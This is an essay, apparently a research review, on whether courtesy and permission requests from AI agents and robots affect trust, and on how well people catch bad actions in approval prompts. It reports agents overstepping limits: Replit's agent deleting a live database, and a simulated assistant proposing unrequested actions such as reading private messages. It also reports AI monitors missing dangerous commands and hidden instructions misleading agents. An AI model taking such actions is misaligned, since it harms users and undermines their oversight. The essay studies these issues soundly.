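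Another courtesy in the same data shows why we should be cautious about inferring cause from these associations. Advisers who acknowledged the participant's point of view, with phrases like "that's a common thought", had 0.39 times the odds of success of those who didn't. They were probably responding to resistance rather than causing it, and the association disappeared once the researchers allowed for other features of the conversation.

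GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Yet in the groups whose adviser was right half the time, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of those who disagreed in the first conversation, and GPT-4.5 persuaded 77%. The models and participants differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, but an AI evidently doesn't need much flattery to be persuasive. Experiments that control the flattery can better measure its effect.

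### When courtesy has room to work

High starting trust limits what any courtesy can add. If 83% of people already accept an adviser's answer, a courtesy can win over at most the other 17%. If flattery multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.55, it would raise acceptance from 83% to about 88%, but from 40% to about 51%. An experiment that tests courtesy on a system people already trust may therefore find almost no effect, even if the same courtesy would matter a good deal for a system they had begun to doubt.

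Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, found this pattern with a robotic dog. Eighty students took turns with it to search for cubes that would help them crack a code. Each student met only one version of the dog. It either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. With some students, it also followed them around, danced when they succeeded and hung its head when they didn't. With the others, it kept its distance and ignored them. The students then solved nine visual puzzles. The dog pointed to an answer before they chose theirs, and it was wrong on five.

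When the dog had been good at searching, students followed its wrong answers equally often whether it was attentive or distant. When it had been bad at searching, they followed the attentive dog's wrong answers more often than the distant dog's, and about as often as those of the competent dogs. Trust ratings showed the same pattern more strongly. In interviews, 68% of students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those who had worked with the incompetent and distant one.

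This is a serious problem for the claim that manners explain little, because considerate behaviour offset failures that the students had seen for themselves. However, the evidence on the students' behaviour is borderline, because the difference between the two incompetent dogs only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and some students may have made the same mistakes as the dog without following it. The dog's behaviour was also very different from a polite phrase or a permission request, and some students took it as evidence of ability. One said that the dog "sensed me", which showed "how sophisticated it is".

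The results may differ from those for Kumar's robot arm because people were judging different things. Kumar's students rated the faulty robot on the task it had just got wrong. Manor and colleagues' students had to guess how well a dog that was bad at finding cubes would do at puzzles, and nobody told them whether its answers were correct. Its failures at finding cubes were weaker evidence about its ability at puzzles, so its manner could influence them more. Similarly, people often have to decide whether to trust a general-purpose assistant with one kind of task after seeing it succeed or fail at another.

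## The view that asking permission protects users

The robotic dog's attentiveness changed how capable students thought it was, but gave them no more control over what it did. A permission request can give users that control, so on this view it is a safety check and its politeness is incidental.

### The case for asking

Permission requests protect users most directly by letting them refuse an action before it does harm. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to settings that gave the agent too much access. A request that named the database would have given someone a chance to notice before it was deleted. Even users who say yes can see what the agent is about to do, and having to answer interrupts the habit of letting it carry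 on.

Wang and colleagues argue that every current system needs this kind of human involvement. Instructions to an agent rarely cover everything that matters. A user who writes "Fix this bug" hasn't specified whether the agent may change the login system, and even a perfect model can't work out a preference that the user never expressed. Developers could have a second AI model check the agent's actions, but that model would also lack this information. An attacker who misleads the agent with instructions hidden in a file might also mislead the checker.

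Wang and colleagues also point to industry practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15 asked users to approve individual actions, and none relied on a language model alone to decide what was safe. This is weaker evidence. Companies may use prompts because they are easy to build or because they shift responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues themselves think current prompts work badly because users tire of them.

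Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. Practitioners were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and more reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, destructive actions or anything outside the task. This is how people should use a safeguard, but the practitioners were describing their own decisions and may have made themselves look more careful than they are.

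### When to act, ask or do nothing

A system that asked about everything would save its users little work, so designers need a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. Horvitz (1999) set one out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, using LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut used each email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing, depending on which had the best expected result.

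Horvitz expressed the rule in utilities, but costs are easier to follow. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, E the cost of taking an unwanted action, M the cost of leaving users to do a wanted one themselves, and K the cost of answering a question. The expected costs are:

Acting: (1 − p) × E

Doing nothing: p × M

Asking: K

The system should ask when p is between K/M and 1 − K/E. It should do nothing when p is lower and act without asking when p is higher.

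Suppose an assistant has drafted a reply to a client and is 90% sure that the user wants it sent. An unwanted email takes 20 minutes to fix, sending the reply by hand takes 2 minutes, and answering a question takes 12 seconds. With these invented numbers, asking takes the least of the user's time on average when the assistant is between 10% and 99% sure. The table shows how the best choice changes with the circumstances.

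| Expected cost in seconds | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure, as above | 120 | 12 | 108 | Ask |
| 90% sure, but a mistake takes only 1 minute to fix | 6 | 12 | 108 | Act |
| 90% sure, but the question costs a busy user 150 seconds | 120 | 150 | 108 | Do nothing |
| Only 5% sure | 1,140 | 12 | 6 | Do nothing |

This argument for asking permission does not depend on politeness. Horvitz lists courteous behaviour and asking questions as separate principles, and the reason for designing LookOut to ask would be the same if its questions were worded rudely.

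The example assumes that users always answer correctly. This was reasonable for LookOut, which asked people what they wanted. But when a coding agent asks to run a command, the user may also have to judge whether the command is safe, and may not know. If users approved half of the unwanted emails in the first row, the expected loss from asking would rise from 12 seconds to 72, but asking would still be the best option. If the assistant were 98% sure, however, the expected loss from acting would be only 24 seconds, and asking would be worthwhile only if users caught more than half of the unwanted emails. The more accurate a system is, the more carefully users must read its prompts for asking to be worthwhile.

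### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces meant to make readers more careful. They called these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and identified the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

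Two ordinary interfaces showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Of the three forcing interfaces, one made people answer first and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Some participants also worked without any AI.

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 48% with the forcing ones. For the full decision, including the replacement, acceptance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the same questions, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for people using the forcing interfaces and 8% for those using the ordinary ones.

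Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and 67% with the forcing ones. It also suggests that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more reluctant to accept any advice (the threshold rose from about −0.5 to −0.2).

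Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences weren't statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did worst with the interfaces they trusted and liked most, which could limit the use of forcing outside the laboratory. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that doctors and judges may tolerate the extra mental effort but that consumers will usually abandon systems that demand it.

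Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, these people made the best full decision 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the benefit may have been more even than they concluded. The people who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing interfaces significantly less than the ordinary ones.

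None of these interfaces asked permission, but participants could reject the AI's suggestion in all of them. They still accepted most of the wrong ingredients, which weakens the case for the simplest version of this view. The results better support a version in which a request protects people by making them form their own judgement. A typical approval prompt may not do that, since it shows the proposed action before asking for approval.

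### Later tests

Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in those judgements.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used something closer to an approval prompt. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After rating the plan and draft, one group clicked "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, a third had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a fourth did both. Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and gave written feedback,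 which the researchers checked for mentions of the errors.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". The abstract's statement that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance is therefore too strong. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group.

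The experiment doesn't show that a plain button is enough, either. Everyone had already rated the work once, which may have made the "Proceed" group more careful than ordinary users. The draft also existed before anyone clicked, so refusing could not have prevented anything.

### When to ask during a long task

Horvitz's rule covers a single decision, but an agent that fills a shopping cart or edits images takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time. Asking after every step may save the user little work, but if the agent asks only at the end, the user may have to search the whole record for the first mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

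*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to this case. Its model works backwards from the last step to find the stopping points that minimise the expected total time, including the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps it affected. In one example, the agent takes five steps with success rates between 70% and 90%. Once the user has checked the first step, the best times to ask are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

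Researchers tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Each person did every kind of task both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. These checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

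This supports asking early in a task, but both versions asked for confirmation, so the experiment varied only when the agent asked. It measured time and preference rather than the share of wrong steps that people approved. Six of each person's seven tasks also contained an error, which gave people a good reason to look closely. With a more reliable agent, most checks would find nothing wrong. In a small preliminary study with real agents, eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks.

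### Requests to share data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, measured how often people approved requests that they should have refused. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant, which asked to share data with other services for tasks such as booking travel and managing money. Participants could allow or refuse each request, either once or permanently. Some requests included data that the task didn't need. The researchers also asked participants which data they thought each task required.

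| Share of requests approved | User thought the data necessary | User thought the data unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| Task did not need the data | 78% | 38% |

Without the permission requests, the assistant would have shared all the data it asked for, so the requests did protect some data. How much they protected depended on whether people could tell what the task required. When people wrongly thought unnecessary data was required, they approved 78% of the requests for it, not far below the 89% for data that was required. When they correctly recognized that data was unnecessary, they still approved more than a third of the requests.

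People were more careful with sensitive information. They withheld their social security number about 46% of the time when the task needed it, but shared the name of an online workspace 89% of the time when the task didn't need it. Withholding the number would sometimes have stopped the assistant from doing its job, though people may have chosen to put privacy first.

These figures probably overstate how careful people are in everyday use. Participants answered questions about their privacy concerns at the start, and every request came with a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. But the scenarios were imaginary, so approving a bad request had no consequences for them. No group used an assistant that shared data without asking, so the study can't show whether prompts work better than alternatives such as a visible log with a cancel button.

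### What the view predicts

If asking permission protects users, they should accept a smaller share of an AI system's wrong actions when it asks first. A fair test would compare a system that asks first with one that acts unless the user cancels. A system that users can't stop would be a poor comparison, because even refusing requests at random would block some wrong actions.

Salerno and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. As this view predicts, approving actions one at a time blocked more overreach than rules that users wrote themselves. However, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

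## Does being asked make people trust or comply more?

Yan's participants approved most of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about, possibly because the request itself reassured them. A system that checks first seems careful, so people may be less careful themselves. Asking permission could then weaken the protection it is meant to provide.

### A chatbot that books business trips

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested how a confirmation step affects people's opinion of an AI assistant. Employed adults in Germany role-played an employee requesting a business trip by typing to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough information from the conversation. The other showed participants the details it had inferred and filed the request only after they confirmed them. Both versions used the same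 small language model. Participants then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, transparency, ease of use and usefulness, and how much autonomy they had felt.

The abstract gives 451 participants, but the analysis covers 462, of whom 233 had the automatic version and 229 the one that asked. The five ratings taken together differed slightly between the versions (Pillai's trace = 0.024, p = 0.047). This means that the version explained about 2.4% of the variation in a combined score that weights the five ratings to separate the two groups as much as possible.

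No single rating differed significantly. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 1.000 for trust, autonomy, ease of use and usefulness. Transparency came closest to significance, at 0.213. The correction multiplies the original p-values and caps them at 1, so a value of 1.000 is possible even when the two averages differ. With about 230 people per version, the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in trust even after correction. A large effect of asking is unlikely in this setting, but the study could have missed a small one.

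Hennekeuser and colleagues conclude that whether the chatbot acts or asks shapes users' overall experience. A p-value of 0.047 is weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially as the published tests don't show which version people preferred, or in what respect. They present a second analysis as confirmation, but it tested the version, age and gender together, so it can't show that the version contributed anything. The three factors combined explained 3.5% of the variation. Age and gender had clearer effects. Younger people found the chatbot more transparent and more useful, and men found it more useful than women did.

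The trust questionnaire is also poorly suited to measuring overtrust. Two of its four statements were that the chatbot would not take advantage of the participant and would not act harmfully, and the other two were general statements of trust. None was about whether the chatbot would get the trip right. The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's competence either, and participants kept going until the chatbot told them it had created the request. So the study tests whether asking raises trust, but it can't show whether anyone's trust was too high.

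The confirmation step was polite and gave people real control, but they didn't report significantly more autonomy. Perhaps one more question at the end of a form felt like a formality, particularly when the trip was imaginary and a mistake would have no consequences. People might react differently if the assistant were about to spend their own money.

### Having a say

Research on people gives some reason to expect an effect, although this experiment did not find one. Psychologists who study fairness have found that people judge a decision partly by whether they had a say in it. In the best-known experiment, by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students worked towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some could give it only afterwards, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too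 late to change the goal still thought it fairer than students with no say did.

*Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. By analogy, users might think well of an assistant for asking even if they always say yes.

Other evidence suggests that people mostly want influence. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* surveyed 157 production workers about how their employer set budgets. Having a say was linked to perceived fairness through the control it gave workers, but the survey did not confirm that expressing a view mattered for its own sake. *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues, 1996) re-examined the role of voice in settling disputes because conflicting data had called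 it into question.

Fairness could still lead to overtrust indirectly. *High procedural fairness* summarises research in which people's support for a decision, and for those who made it, depended less on how good the outcome was for them when they thought the procedure was fair. If users likewise kept supporting an assistant after bad results because it had consulted them, they would be discounting the best evidence they have about its competence. Hennekeuser's experiment could not test this, because the chatbot never produced a bad result.

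This analogy is loose, because the research concerns managers and other authorities with power over the people they consult, whereas an assistant is supposed to take orders. People can also believe that a court gave them a fair hearing and still think it reached the wrong verdict. And when a machine ignores their answer, people can see that it did, as when Kumar's polite robot arm brought the wrong cube.

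### More control, more disclosure

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, suspected that privacy controls can lead people to reveal more, much as some research suggests that people who wear seat belts drive more recklessly, which offsets part of the safety gain. People can control whether they release a piece of information, but they have little control over what others do with it afterwards. If they concentrate on the first kind of control, they may forget about the second.

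In their first experiment, they invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus website, with 40 questions that the students could skip. Half the students learned that the site would publish their profile. The others learned that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which reduced both their control and their risk. The second group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group, even though the lower risk should have made them more willing to answer. They also had less reason to fill in a profile that might never appear, but they don't seem to have made less effort, because they wrote about as much as the first group in reply to open-ended questions.

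A second experiment, with 200 students, added a riskier audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff could see the site as well as students. When publication was certain, the presence of staff made less difference, as if control over release had distracted people from who would be reading. (The published statistics for the certain group don't agree with each other, so the exact size of that remaining difference is unclear.)

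The third experiment comes closest to a permission request. Researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about things like stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they intended to publish the anonymous answers. One group read that answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. A second group could tick one box to agree to the publication of all their answers, and a third had a separate box for each question. A fourth had the single box plus three more, for gender, age and country of birth. If students left a box empty, the researchers would not publish.

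Every student who was given a single box ticked it, and everyone in the fourth group also released all three personal details, which make a person much easier to identify. Students with the single box answered and released about 25 percentage points more of the questions than students whose permission was only implied, and students with separate boxes answered and released about 36 points more than that same implied-permission group.

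This comparison nearly isolates the effect of being asked. Students in every group could keep an answer out of print by leaving the question blank, and the main difference was whether the researchers asked outright for permission to publish. The boxes also let students answer the researchers without being published, but nobody with a single box did so. Brandimarte and colleagues got consistent results from a version in which publication was the default.

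The groups had only 30-odd students each, though, and the students had some reason to trust the university researchers they were dealing with. The experiment also measured disclosure rather than trust. Students with explicit control reported less concern about privacy, which accounted for part of the increase in disclosure, but feeling less worried is different from believing that someone is competent.

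The result probably transfers to software better than the research on fairness does, because the students were responding to tick boxes on a form, which is similar to responding to an app's request for access to data. For an AI agent, the equivalent risk is that people give it more to do because they know it will ask first. Suppose users let an agent handle 20 tasks a week if it never asks and 50 if it does, and it gets 10% of tasks wrong. The agent that never asks makes 2 mistakes a week. The one that asks proposes 5, and if users approve half of them, it makes 2.5.

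If users approve a share *a* of wrong actions, asking reduces the total number of mistakes only if delegation grows by less than a factor of 1/*a*. Wu and colleagues found that people approved 38% of data requests they recognised as unneeded, which would put the limit at about 2.6 times as much delegation. For unneeded requests that people took to be necessary, the rate was 78% and the limit would be about 1.3 times. Beyond these limits, users might still knowingly accept the extra mistakes because more delegation also means more useful work, but they would be wrong to think that the prompts had made them safer overall. Brandimarte's experiments with students can't show whether permission requests make people delegate more, which would have to be tested in experiments on agents.

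### "But you are free to refuse"

People who are asked for permission also learn that they can say no, and this alone may make them more likely to say yes. Fundraisers and researchers have tried adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to requests for things like a bus fare or a few minutes for a survey. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 studies with more than 22,000 people found that the phrase doubled the chance that people would say yes. The exact words mattered little, and "do not feel obliged" worked just as well. The effect was weaker when the request was not made face to face, but it still appeared in email.

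A later review makes the effect look much less certain. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people, following a plan registered in advance. Overall, the phrase had a medium effect (g = 0.44, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups). But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That range includes no effect and one nearly as large as the overall average.

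Fillon and colleagues also estimated that if researchers reran studies like these, 6% would give a significant result, barely above the 5% expected by chance if the phrase did nothing. Most recent studies were too small to detect even the effect that Carpenter had reported. The technique may work, but the published studies can't establish that it does.

Even if the effect were reliable, it would be hard to generalize to AI prompts. It was strongest face to face, where refusing is awkward and a reminder of one's freedom might relieve the pressure. Refusing a dialog box is rarely awkward, and people can already see from a "Deny" button that they may refuse.

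The technique is more useful for showing that people can comply with a request without trusting whoever makes it. A passer-by who hands over a bus fare may have no view on whether the stranger is honest, and the phrase gives no new evidence about it. Similarly, a user may approve an action because they want it done, are in a hurry or feel that refusing seems rude. A high approval rate would not distinguish between these reasons.

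### A robot at the dormitory door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested this distinction in practice with a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which said "Hello! Would you let me in?" to people as they approached. In some trials it stood inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a box of cookies labeled with the name of an invented delivery company and added that it was making a delivery. The researchers then interviewed people and asked them to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5.

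| | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped | Average trust rating, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1.80 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 3.10 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 | 3.06 |

People on their own were four times as likely to let the robot in when it carried cookies, but their trust ratings were almost the same with or without them. The people the robot asked to let it out gave the lowest ratings, yet they helped more often than those who met the robot outside without cookies. That difference in helping could easily be chance, and several of the people asked to let the robot out refused the interview. Across all the trials, people who trusted the robot more tended to help it more (a correlation of 0.38), but trust explained only about 15% of the variation in helping. People also gave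 their ratings after the encounter, so having just helped the robot may have raised their trust scores.

The robot's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more. People who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody gave that reason about the delivery robot. Being in a group mattered too, since groups usually let the plain robot in. Some people helped for reasons unrelated to the robot's reliability, including one who wanted a video for Snapchat.

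Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as believing that the robot will not deceive anyone or put them at risk. Some cases don't fit that definition. In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it in anyway. People who suspect a bomb can hardly believe that the robot poses no risk, so they complied without trusting it. The figure of 13 may also exaggerate how many people knowingly helped a suspected bomb, because the interviewers asked those who had helped about their concerns but asked those who had refused for their reasons, and the first question is more likely to bring up a passing worry.

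Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust* reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was entitled to enter. In one trial, a member of a group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

Booth's experiment doesn't show that asking made people more willing to help, because the robot asked in every trial. To test this, the experiment would have needed a robot that waited silently at the door or held up a sign. It also had no human visitor for comparison. In an older test at American airports, undercover agents followed staff into restricted areas on 71 of 75 attempts, so people may be no more careless with robots than with each other.

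Other robot studies have varied the way a robot asks. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, describe a robot that kept people helping it for nearly 30% longer by using a script matched to their cultural background, and another that got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. They worry that such cues trigger social instincts that people can't easily override, even when they know how the robot operates. If so, consent to a robot's request may be less free than it looks. They also note that people can be more compliant with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen, so these results, like Booth's, may overstate how much a chatbot's requests would influence people.

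People pay some attention to what a robot asks them to do. In a home experiment by Salem and colleagues, which Booth's paper describes, a robot asked visitors to do odd things, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot. The visitors were less willing to do things they couldn't undo.

### Asking before touching

A robot's request seems to matter most when it involves touch. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) points out that consent between people and robots involves touch and personal distance, which ordinary consent forms ignore. The paper, which reports no experiment, proposes that a robot should get fresh consent directly from the person before doing anything irreversible, and it counts physical contact with someone vulnerable as irreversible.

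One of its scenarios shows that agreeing to a request can mean little. A patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The nurse passes the job of delivering medicine to a second robot, which has a third give it to the patient. The patient has complied with the nurse's request but may have no opinion of the robot that gives them the medicine.

A robot that asks before touching someone also gives them time to brace themselves, pull away or refuse. An experimenter could separate these benefits from the effect of politeness by having the robot announce the touch to one group and ask the other for permission. In both groups, the robot would pause for the same length of time before contact and stop if anyone objected.

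## Do people check what they approve?

A robot that stops when someone objects protects people only if they notice a problem, and the same is true of AI agents that ask for approval. A coding agent may show dozens of approval prompts in a session, and each one helps only if the user reads it and can tell a bad action from a good one. In 2026, several researchers tested whether users do this by placing bad actions among ordinary ones and counting how many people approved them.

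### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest controlled study. Claude Code is the AI company's coding agent, which long asked users by default before running commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

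Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, since people who keep seeing harmless prompts have less reason to read the next one.

However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may be those who click through quickly, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by randomly assigning testers in advance to meet the command after 5 prompts or after 50, but its account doesn't say whether it did.

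Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (how well they told bad actions from good ones). In everyday use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of all prompts. If testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity was zero, meaning they refused the dangerous command no more often than harmless ones.

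The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command and less reason than ordinary users to read the prompts. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, so the true rate for ordinary users could be higher or lower.

The company also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode makes the product more useful because the agent can work for hours without stopping, and the worse people do at checking, the safer auto mode looks by comparison. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps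 won't make them behave safely, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11%.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious, saying that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. The case for replacing prompts therefore depends on how many people check this carefully, and the tester study is the main evidence that few do.

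People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players knew the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. By contrast, Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous.

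The players and commands differed between the two studies, and people who choose to play a computer security game probably know more than most about the subject. Still, a gap this wide suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. But looking for danger can also lead people to block safe commands. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

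### Approval rates in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post gave 93%. Neither figure by itself shows that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are for routine commands, but it suspects that many users approve them by reflex. As evidence, it points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. But a plan describes a whole approach to a task, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach. A single command offers much less to disagree with, especially if it follows from a plan the user has already accepted. To compare the two rates fairly, we would need to know how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

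Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many actions that users approved in advance without seeing them.

Some evidence from real projects suggests that people let harmful actions through. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

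### Actions that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry and described the assistant's actions in plain language, because software commands are hard for most people to read. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride, were necessary for the tasks it had been given. Yan calls the other seven overreach because they went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages.

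One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8. They were clearly paying some attention, but they still let through two overreaching actions in five. (Salerno and colleagues' summary of the study, that people approved most of the overreach, is true only of a different group, who wrote their own rules.)

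Approval varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the others, which included buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading recent bank transactions. Excluding the phone call lowers the overall approval rate for overreach to 32%.

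Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Someone might be glad of a reminder to buy $12 insurance, for example. The money and messages were also imaginary. The 40.3% is better understood as the share of unrequested actions people accepted than as the share of errors they missed.

### People who wrote their own rules

A second group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about overreaching actions, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

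The two percentages cover different sets of decisions, so they don't show that writing rules made people careless, for instance by making them feel protected. The first group received a prompt for every overreaching action, while the second received one only where their own rule was "ask". People who had chosen "never" blocked those actions without seeing a prompt, so the 66.8% leaves out many of the refusals that the most cautious people would have made. Yan therefore treats the difference as an association, not as an effect of writing rules.

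This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If we include the actions that people's rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60.4% of all overreach went ahead in the second group, well above the 40.3% in the first. But the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions, and 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger without them. The design with rules seems to have given weaker protection, but we can't tell from the experiment which part of it was responsible.

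Some of the rule-writers' approvals contradicted what they had said earlier. Before the task, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer said the assistant should never do something and later received a prompt for it. They approved 24 of those prompts. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may not have thought about it much.

In a third group, an AI model let routine actions through and the assistant asked about only ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The instructions told these 44 people that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, so getting fewer prompts and knowing why they appeared did not make them noticeably stricter than people who answered all 18. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the rule-writers, who stopped the least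 overreach.

### What the prompt shows

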